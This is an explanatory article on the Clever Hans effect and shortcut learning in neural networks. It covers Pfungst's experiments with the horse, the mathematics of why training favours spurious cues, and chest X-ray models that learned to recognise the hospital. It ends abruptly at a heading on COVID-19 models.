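# Black-box neural networks in scientific prediction and the Clever Hans problem

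## What did Clever Hans do, and what is a black-box model in science?

A neural network is a computer model with a large set of adjustable numbers, which a program fits to examples. Scientists use such models to predict things such as diseases from scans, the activity of molecules and the properties of materials. The predictions are often accurate, but it is much harder to find out what in the data a network responds to, so people call these models black boxes. Even an accurate network can be relying on something that merely happens to accompany the right answer, such as a mark in the corner of an image.

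The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings collected for medical research, gives a typical current definition: a model performs strongly by using features that are irrelevant to the task but correlate with the labels in the dataset. "Shortcut learning" is a closely related term.

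The psychologist who worked out what Clever Hans was doing was in much the same position as someone with a black-box model today. He could ask the horse questions and observe its answers, but he could not look inside to see how it produced them.

### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of numbers, and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the free exhibitions that followed, held around noon in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave calendar dates, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Other people could get correct answers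 from him while von Osten was away, which made ordinary fraud hard to believe.

People proposed many theories about how Hans got his answers. One observer was sure the signal came from von Osten's slouch hat, and another thought it came from his hand moving to the pocket full of carrots. Someone else proposed N-rays, a supposed radiation from the working brain.

In September 1904 thirteen men examined the horse, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who ran the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin. Newspapers called the group a commission, but Stumpf wrote in his introduction to Pfungst's book that it "had been delegated by no one". The men asked only whether von Osten or anyone else was giving Hans intentional signals. The circus manager, who knew trainers' tricks, watched von Osten's whole body, while the others each watched a different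 part. They found no intentional signals, and in their report they cleared von Osten of trickery and asked for a proper scientific investigation.

In its report, the commission also ruled out unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar. Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not said. Still, a group of competent and honest observers had looked at the signal for hours and missed it. If Stumpf expected any signal, it was a faint whisper. He did not believe that a horse could see a movement too small for a circus manager to notice.

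### Pfungst's experiments

Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's, ran the main experiments in October and November 1904, many of them in a canvas tent in the same courtyard. He first gave Hans problems whose answers no person present knew. An assistant would hold up a card so that only Hans could see the numeral on it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had both. Pfungst then repeated the problem with the questioner knowing the answer.

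| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 tests correct | 8% of 49 tests correct |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Mixing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not mattered as much as the totals. Von Osten explained failures by saying that Hans noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played pranks. In one series, von Osten himself asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then 8 once he had looked at the card. He tapped 8 for an unseen 4, then 4 once von Osten had looked, and the pattern continued down the list. Tiredness could not explain these failures, because Hans answered every second question correctly.

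Pfungst found that withholding the answer is easy to get wrong. When he tested the horse's knowledge of the calendar, it got 4 of 14 answers right. The groom happened to be present and turned out to know the weekdays for exactly those four dates. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the groom could not work out either, the horse stopped answering correctly.

So Hans needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst began blocking the ways he might be getting it. He fitted the horse with blinders fifteen centimetres square. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he couldn't see the questioner, but 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders both times, so his failures can't be explained by the blinders bothering him.

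Tests with smaller blinders had given unclear results. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen around the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as tests without sight. Counted that way, Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone, which would suggest that vision played no part. Blocking a source of information incompletely is worse than not blocking it at all, because the results then look like evidence that the source does not matter.

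By then Pfungst had spotted the cue while watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, usually to watch the hoof, and Hans started to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's tension eased, his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. When Pfungst later studied the head movement in the laboratory, it seldom reached a millimetre.

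This also explained several things that admirers had taken for signs of intelligence. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, and a deeper lean made the horse tap faster. To admirers, it looked as though Hans wanted to finish sooner. He was often wrong by exactly one because the jerk came a moment too early or too late, which made the error look like a slip in counting. His answers were dependable up to three and a half metres from the questioner and never correct beyond four and a half. Von Osten, who asked most of the questions in those distance trials, thought the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing.

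All of this evidence was still observational, and some of it was shaky. To check that the jerk came before the horse stopped, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed the horse. For Pfungst himself and for Schillings, a zoologist who often worked with Hans, the order was mostly as expected. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the watches showed the opposite order in all eight tests of Stumpf's first series. Results improved with practice, but a determined sceptic could still have doubted them.

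Pfungst settled the question by giving the cue deliberately. When he bent forward without asking anything, Hans began to tap. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, he got 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. Pfungst reported these tests at length and regarded them as the decisive proof, although popular accounts sometimes claim that he never managed to produce wrong answers on purpose. He wrote that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". Tests with blinders could show only that the horse needed to see something, while the deliberate cue showed that this particular movement was enough to control the tapping, whatever the sum.

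Pfungst also varied the questioner. About forty people got at least some answers out of Hans, which made a private code between horse and owner very unlikely but did not show that the horse could calculate. Schillings arrived a sceptic and left convinced after getting correct answers himself, but he had given Hans the cue without realising it. To see how common the movement was, Pfungst played the horse's part in the laboratory, standing next to people who were concentrating on a number, tapping with his hand, and stopping when he thought he saw a signal. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of involuntary movement. Changing the questioner was therefore a weak test, since the new one would almost certainly give the cue too.

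In a better version of the test, Pfungst asked 21 questions to which he did not know the answers, in front of about twenty interested spectators who did. Hans got two right. The spectators' knowledge was mostly useless to him because he was watching Pfungst.

Nobody had set out to train Hans to watch heads. Pfungst called the habit "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". Von Osten rewarded correct answers, so Hans got the same carrot for stopping when the questioner's head went up as he would have got for calculating.

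### What a neural network is, and why people call it a black box

Training a neural network also consists of rewarding correct answers, in a sense that takes a little mathematics to make exact.

The network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Sturm (2016) examined one such system in *The "Horse" Inside*. It takes ten seconds of recorded music and names one of six ballroom dances, such as waltz or tango. The recording enters as 220,500 numbers, one for each sample of the sound wave. A fixed procedure condenses these into a smaller set of measurements, which a neural network uses to choose a dance. For an X-ray, the input numbers would be the brightness of each pixel, and for a molecule they might be a coded list of atoms and bonds.

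The network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = g(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the weights, b the constants and g the nonlinear function. The output h becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The weights and constants in all the layers are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

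Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Researchers collect examples x₁, …, xₙ with known answers y₁, …, yₙ, which they call labels. They then measure how badly the network f, with parameters θ, does on them:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. During training, a program works out whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce L, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The formula contains only outputs and labels, so it has no term for reaching the answer the way a doctor or a musician would.

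A network with enough parameters can drive L very low by more or less memorising its examples. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, in which they set part of the data aside before training and score the finished network on that part. A good score shows that the network has learned some regularity that holds beyond its training examples. An external test is stricter because it uses data collected elsewhere, for example at another hospital.

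In Sturm's field, researchers usually took a good score on held-out data as evidence that a system had acquired some musical knowledge, and an annual contest had ranked thousands of systems by such scores. The deep-learning method he examined had won one of the contest's categories in 2013, with 77.6% accuracy on Latin music. Sturm accepted that the dance system had learned something and asked what it had learned. He called a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but actually does not, and he proposed adapting Pfungst's controlled experiments to test whether the dance system was one.

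He needed experiments because reading a network's parameters reveals very little. The term "black box" predates today's neural networks. W. Ross Ashby's 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* used it for systems that are not wholly open to direct observation. A neural network is a slightly odd fit for this description, because anyone with a copy can print out every weight and follow every multiplication, unless a company keeps the parameters secret. But those millions of numbers do not come with a translation into terms a scientist could check, such as "it responds to fluid in the lower lung". In this subject, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose users do not understand how it gets from one to the other.

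### Target, cue and confounder

Suppose a team collects 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Hospital A, which treats the serious cases, contributes 450 X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 50 from patients without it. Hospital B contributes 50 from patients with pneumonia and 450 from patients without it. The machine at hospital A prints a small letter in the corner of every image.

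Pneumonia is the target, which the model is meant to recognise. The letter is a cue, meaning that it accompanies the right answer but isn't what the model was meant to learn. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked both to how the image looks and to how likely the patient is to be ill. A network that outputs "pneumonia" whenever the letter is there, and "healthy" otherwise, gets 900 of the 1,000 images right without using any of the lung pixels. It will also score about 90% on held-out images from the same two hospitals, since the letter is there too. It fails on the cue-conflicting cases, the 100 images where the letter doesn't match the diagnosis. At a third hospital that prints no letter, it will label every patient healthy.

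The link between letter and illness is a spurious correlation, meaning that it exists in this dataset but nothing makes it hold elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how models that rely on such features tend to fail under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from the data they were trained on.

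Perhaps the team in this example should have seen the letter, but a cue may also be something no one on the team has thought of as a variable, such as a texture or a faint difference between two scanners. Ashby pointed out that any physical object has endless variables. A pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, a chemical make-up and a film of moisture on its surface, and the experimenter has to choose which of these to record. Someone who feeds whole images to a network leaves most of that choice to the training procedure.

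### How far the comparison with the horse goes

The main point of the comparison is that correct answers show only that the output is correct, not how the system arrived at it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Hans to make this point. *Model Science* (2025) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reason" and cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

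The often-repeated story of an army network that was supposed to find tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones is a legend and should stay off the list of examples. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions but no original source. The story may have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in the 1960s, but nobody seems to have confirmed the suspicion behind it. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, calls the historical details "shaky" and keeps the story as a teaching aid, though the documented cases make that unnecessary.

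The comparison has limits. It does not imply that a network cheats or has a mind. Showing that a network relies on a cue also takes evidence about that particular model, not just a high score. Hans was unusual in relying entirely on the cue. He could not do arithmetic, so without the cue his score fell to 10% or less. A network can use both the target and a cue, and so lose only part of its accuracy when the cue is removed. A feature that looks like a cue may also turn out to be a real property of the disease or molecule that scientists have no concept for yet, a possibility the philosopher Florian Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem".

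The most practical difference is that Hans got his cue from a person who knew the answer, while a network usually gets its cue from the data. Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer therefore removed Hans's cue. Hiding the labels from a network in a held-out test does not remove its cue, because the letter is still printed in the corner of the X-ray. To repeat what Pfungst did with his hidden cards, researchers need cases in which the cue is absent or points to the wrong answer, and a random split of the original data supplies very few of those.

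## Why can a network score well without learning the target?

A network that follows a cue can pass a held-out test because the test data contain the cue too. It is less obvious why training produces such a network when the data also contain the target, which is sometimes more reliable than the cue.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Most later work starts from this definition. In the paper's toy example, a small network sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better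 than chance when the researchers changed the positions.

At least three rules would have classified the original pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass a test on pictures made in the same way, and nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the rule the researchers intended. A held-out test exposes overfitting, such as memorising the training examples, but a shortcut passes that test and fails only when the data change.

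This definition has a weakness, since it depends on which changes someone thinks of trying. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead starts from the input features, and calls a feature relevant to a task if people intend the model to use it. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the task. The water behind a bird is irrelevant if someone wants to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if they want to classify them by habitat.

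The survey also separates spurious correlations by their source. Some exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds do spend more time near it. Others come from how someone collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling would remove the signature, but even a perfectly random sample of the world's birds would still show the correlation with water.

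Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, turn reliance on a cue into a number by comparing pairs of examples. For each pair, they score 1 if the model gives both examples the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if not. They average this over two sets of pairs:

S(cue) = the average over pairs with different cues but the same target

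S(target) = the average over pairs with the same cue but different targets

shortcut bias = (S(target) − S(cue)) / 2

A network that reads only the printed letter on the X-rays gives different answers for two pneumonia patients if only one scan has the letter, so S(cue) is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a sick and a healthy patient if both scans have the letter, so S(target) is 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A network that always gets the diagnosis right has a bias of 0.

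Li and colleagues also prove that every model with an accuracy between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature. Their definition of a feature is wide enough to include the model's own output, so the shortcut may not be a cue that a scientist could find and name.

### How a cue-follower wins the held-out test

Suppose two labels are equally common, and a cue agrees with the label in 95% of cases. One model predicts the label from the cue alone, so it is right 95% of the time. Another reads the target, which is difficult, and is right 85% of the time, with errors that don't depend on the cue. A team tests both models on 1,000 held-out cases.

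| Test cases | Model that follows the cue | Model that reads the target |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 held-out cases | 95% | 85% |
| The 950 where cue and label agree | 100% | 85% |
| The 50 cue-conflicting cases | 0% | 85% |
| New data where cue and label are unrelated | 50% | 85% |

The team would choose the network that follows the cue because it scores ten points higher. It gets all 50 cases where the cue conflicts with the label wrong, but these are only 5% of the test. At a new site where the cue is unrelated to the label, it does no better than chance.

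Giving one model both sources of information does not help here. The cue is right and the target-reader wrong in 14.25% of all cases (0.95 × 0.15), while the reverse is true in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85), so the model gets the best held-out score by following the cue whenever the two disagree. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious correlation can improve the test loss on data from the same source. In such cases the training procedure works properly, but the team gave it a goal that a model meets better by using the cue than by learning the target.

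The obvious remedy is to stop averaging over all the cases. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits the data into groups by label and cue and reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. In the worked example, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the cue-follower and 85% for the target-reader, which reverses their ranking.

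The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56, and reached 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures overall, but only 60.0% on its worst group, the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately. The gap was wider for a network that judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. It scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

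Worst-group accuracy is easy to compute once somebody has recorded the cue for each test case, but they have to suspect the cue before they can record it. The test set also needs enough cases where the cue conflicts with the correct label. At a rate of 50 in 1,000, a small medical study may have only a handful.

### Equal scores, different models

In the worked example, the cue-follower scored higher. Often the two models score the same, and the held-out test then gives no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave quite differently on other data, and which one a team gets depends on choices that nobody thought important.

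Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days starts out growing at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But in this model the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. Both pairs of values fit the early counts perfectly, so the pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search.

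D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

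They found the same pattern in genetics. Many neighbouring genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the rest. The team trained 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using different stand-ins, on data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The models performed about equally well on other British participants but varied widely on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The evidence from medical imaging was more mixed. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease disagreed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, and this difference was fairly clear statistically. For a network that classified skin conditions, most of the variation between skin types could have been due to chance.

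Because of underspecification, a bad result at a new site need not mean there is a problem with the data. Training with a different random seed may have produced a better model with the same held-out score. But there is good evidence that training does not choose evenly among models with the same score, so repeated runs may never produce one that has learned the target.

### Why training favours the easy feature

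Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. For a long time, researchers mostly saw it as a benefit, because it helps explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their data still do well on new examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias can be extreme.

Shah and colleagues measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. If the positive examples all lie to the right of zero and the negative ones to the left, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the classifier needs four. They built datasets with one single-cut feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the single-cut feature. Scrambling all the banded features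 left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while scrambling the single-cut feature reduced accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 banded features. When the researchers removed the single-cut feature, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn them.

In another test, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known network designs all used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

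The most important result for science came from making the simple feature less reliable, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature and scored about 95%, and none of the learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings the researchers tried changed this. Here, relying on the simple feature lowered the held-out score, so the statistics of the data cannot explain why the networks used it.

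The researchers chose these artificial datasets to make the effect as stark as possible. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photographs with a spectral analysis, which treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. By this measure, networks do respond to the photographs, which would suggest that a network can learn more about the complicated half than its ordinary outputs show. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports something close to the original finding using more natural images. Across different random seeds, the networks repeatedly relied on a few low-frequency components, the gradual variations across an image, although the many components carrying fine detail had greater predictive power.

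"Simple" is ambiguous, since a feature can be easy for a network in several ways. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They made a feature more available by scaling it up, or less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the feature than the best possible statistical classifier would, because some reliance on a predictive feature is sensible.

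When the target feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85% of the time, scaling the cue up 64-fold was enough to make networks rely on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models, which have no nonlinear function between their layers, showed almost none of this bias. Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this contrast for very wide two-layer networks, though the proof relies on several approximations.

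In images, a large object is more available than a small one. The same team showed a network pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied more on its colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. Backgrounds may cause so much trouble because they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. When the researchers shrank the visible background in Waterbirds pictures or removed its colour, accuracy improved on birds in the wrong habitat.

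### A cue against a perfect feature, step by step

A model with two weights can show how a less reliable feature gains more influence than a more reliable one. Logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-layer network, computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability for each of two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Here x₁ is a cue of size 3 whose sign agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and x₂ is a target feature of size 1 whose sign always agrees. The penalty for each example is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and both weights start at zero.

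Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight at a rate equal to the average of

(1 − p) · y · x

over the examples, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. At the start p is ½ for every example. The weights therefore grow at these rates:

cue: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

target: ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5

Each weight is multiplied by its feature before it affects the score, so the cue's contribution grows at 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 and the target's at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A feature's size counts twice, because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and makes each unit of weight add more to the score. The cue's contribution grows about eight times as fast as the target's, even though the cue is wrong in one case out of twenty and the target feature is never wrong.

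If each update moves the weights by 0.1 times these rates, the cue keeps its lead for about 230 updates. The contributions are about 1.8 from the cue and 0.3 from the target after 10 updates, and about 2.2 and 1.1 after 100. As long as the cue contributes more, the model gets every conflicting case wrong and scores exactly 95%. A team that stopped at 100 updates would have a model that follows the cue, even though the data contain a perfect feature.

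Catching up takes so long because of the factor (1 − p) in the formula. Once the cue has made the model confident about the 95% of cases where the cue agrees, p is close to 1 for those cases and they hardly change the weights. In this example, the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 within 50 updates. By then the target's weight is about 0.7, whereas it would have reached 1.5 without the cue in the data.

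*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and studied it in a setting where one feature is more frequent than another. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that, in networks wide enough to treat as linear in their parameters, this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples.

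Their experiments suggest that the effect goes beyond that special case. They coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed in the test. A standard network got 91.1% of the training examples right but only 23.7% of the test examples. The same kind of network trained on grey digits got 73.0% of the test examples right, close to the best possible score, which was 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network could therefore learn the shapes, but it made little use of them when colour was available.

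Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network trained on the book can reach zero error by finding the arrows. Training then has no error left to reduce, so it no longer pushes the network to learn chess, even though every page contains the information needed to do so.

### When a network can memorise the exceptions

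With enough training, the two-weight model comes to rely almost entirely on the target. As Shah and colleagues note, earlier work proved that a linear model trained for long enough on separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. Any weight on the cue brings the boundary closer to the conflicting cases, so the maximum-margin solution here puts no weight on it. The cue's weight settles at about 0.49 while the target's weight keeps growing very slowly, so the cue's share of the score shrinks towards zero. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that trained linear models show little bias towards available features.

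The recovery depends entirely on the 5% of training cases in which the cue conflicts with the label. Without them, the maximum-margin solution would keep the cue permanently, and the cue would contribute nine times as much as the target.

It also depends on the model having no other way to fit those cases. A large network can usually memorise individual examples by using the noise unique to each real image. We can imitate this by giving the two-weight model 1,000 training examples, each with a private extra input of size 32 that is zero for all the others. The model can now use the cue for the 950 ordinary cases and the private inputs for the 50 exceptions. In the new maximum-margin solution, the cue contributes about 0.64 to the score and the target about 0.21, however long training goes on. The model gets all 1,000 training cases right, but the private inputs don't help with new conflicting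 cases, so it gets those wrong.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this behaviour in practice in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They trained networks of different widths on the celebrity photographs and gave the rare groups extra weight in the penalty, so that errors on blond men would increase it more. The narrowest network could not memorise its training data, and its error on the worst group was 25.6%. Wide networks fitted every training picture and had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's. On simulated data, size no longer did harm when the researchers either replaced the cue with noise or made the conflicting cases as common as the others.

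They attribute this to large models' tendency towards solutions that require little memorising. A model that follows the cue has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that follows a noisy target might have to memorise many more cases, because the target leaves more of them unexplained. Using a smaller network doesn't solve the problem on its own, since networks of every size did badly on the worst group without the extra weight on rare groups.

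A cue can also survive without memorisation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained with a squared-error penalty, on data where most examples share the cue and examples vary within each group. The networks learned the cue faster, and it kept more influence after training. The cue could still dominate when the researchers limited the margin, so they conclude that the tendency towards a large margin is only part of the explanation.

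In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete proof so far that a nonlinear network can learn a cue instead of its target. Their network has two layers, and its target is whether two binary inputs differ, which a linear model cannot compute from those inputs. The cue is a third input that usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses learning of the target. If the cue and label conflict rarely enough, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where they agree and 0% on cases where they conflict. The same amount of data would have been enough to learn the target without the cue. Memorisation cannot be the cause, because the network sees fresh examples at every update.

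The proof requires the share of conflicting cases to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the target. It still retains the cue, and separate parts of the network come to handle the cue and the target.

### Whether longer training or more data helps

If networks often learn the target late, training for longer may help. It did in the two-weight model, and Li and colleagues saw something similar with coloured digits, where a network learned colour at the start and the digits became dominant later. The network also relied less on colour when they used smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, and more when they added noise to the images. Their theory for this assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the cue and the target. Shah and colleagues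 had included batch size in their search and found no setting that helped, so smaller batches seem worth trying but unreliable.

More data can help too, under conditions that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat training as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits it takes to write down the rule, and a cost D(p) for each example, which is larger the worse the rule predicts. With N examples the total is

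L(p) + N · D(p)

A simple cue takes few bits to describe, so using it gives the shorter total description when the number of examples, N, is small. Using the target gives the shorter total once N exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the target divided by the bits it saves per example. If the target takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits and found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order that the theory predicts.

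The same formula implies that, with still more data, a network can benefit from learning complicated cues that identify where each example came from. In the experiment, these cues were watermarks, with a different set for each source. In medicine, they might be faint traces of a particular scanner, which a network trained on a few thousand images would miss. In that case, the network learns the target only at intermediate dataset sizes, relying on a simple cue when it has less data and a complicated one when it has more.

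That range need not exist. In the example with the 95% cue and the 85% target-reader, the cue is easier to describe and also predicts the labels better. It would still predict them better after a million more cases from the same source. To change that, the extra cases would have to come from a source where the cue is weaker.

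## What have medical models learned instead of disease?

Medical researchers often pool data from several hospitals to get more cases, but pooling can create a cue that a model uses instead of signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept images from Indiana for an external test.

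### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on images from two hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network did about as well in Indiana as it had at the hospitals it was trained on. When the team scored it on each of those hospitals separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The 0.931 for the two hospitals combined is unusual because it is far higher than the score at either one alone.

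Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of all the images with a pneumonia label, and the NIH about 80% of those without one. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares. Zech and colleagues tried this on the test images and got 0.861.

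A network can easily apply this rule, because X-rays carry plenty of information about where they come from. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians put a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

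This shows only that the cue was available. To test whether networks used it, the team built five datasets of 20,000 patients. Each had equal numbers from the two hospitals and a 5% pneumonia rate overall. The team varied the strength of the cue by changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
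|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on data from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on data from Indiana. The drop in Indiana is less certain because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. The experiment resembles Pfungst's deliberate nods, because the researchers changed the cue themselves and observed how the answers changed.

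The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

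Some of the difference between the hospitals came from how their images were labelled. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two collections used stricter labels. A network that recognised Mount Sinai images was therefore partly predicting this looser labelling.

### COVID-19 models and the external test

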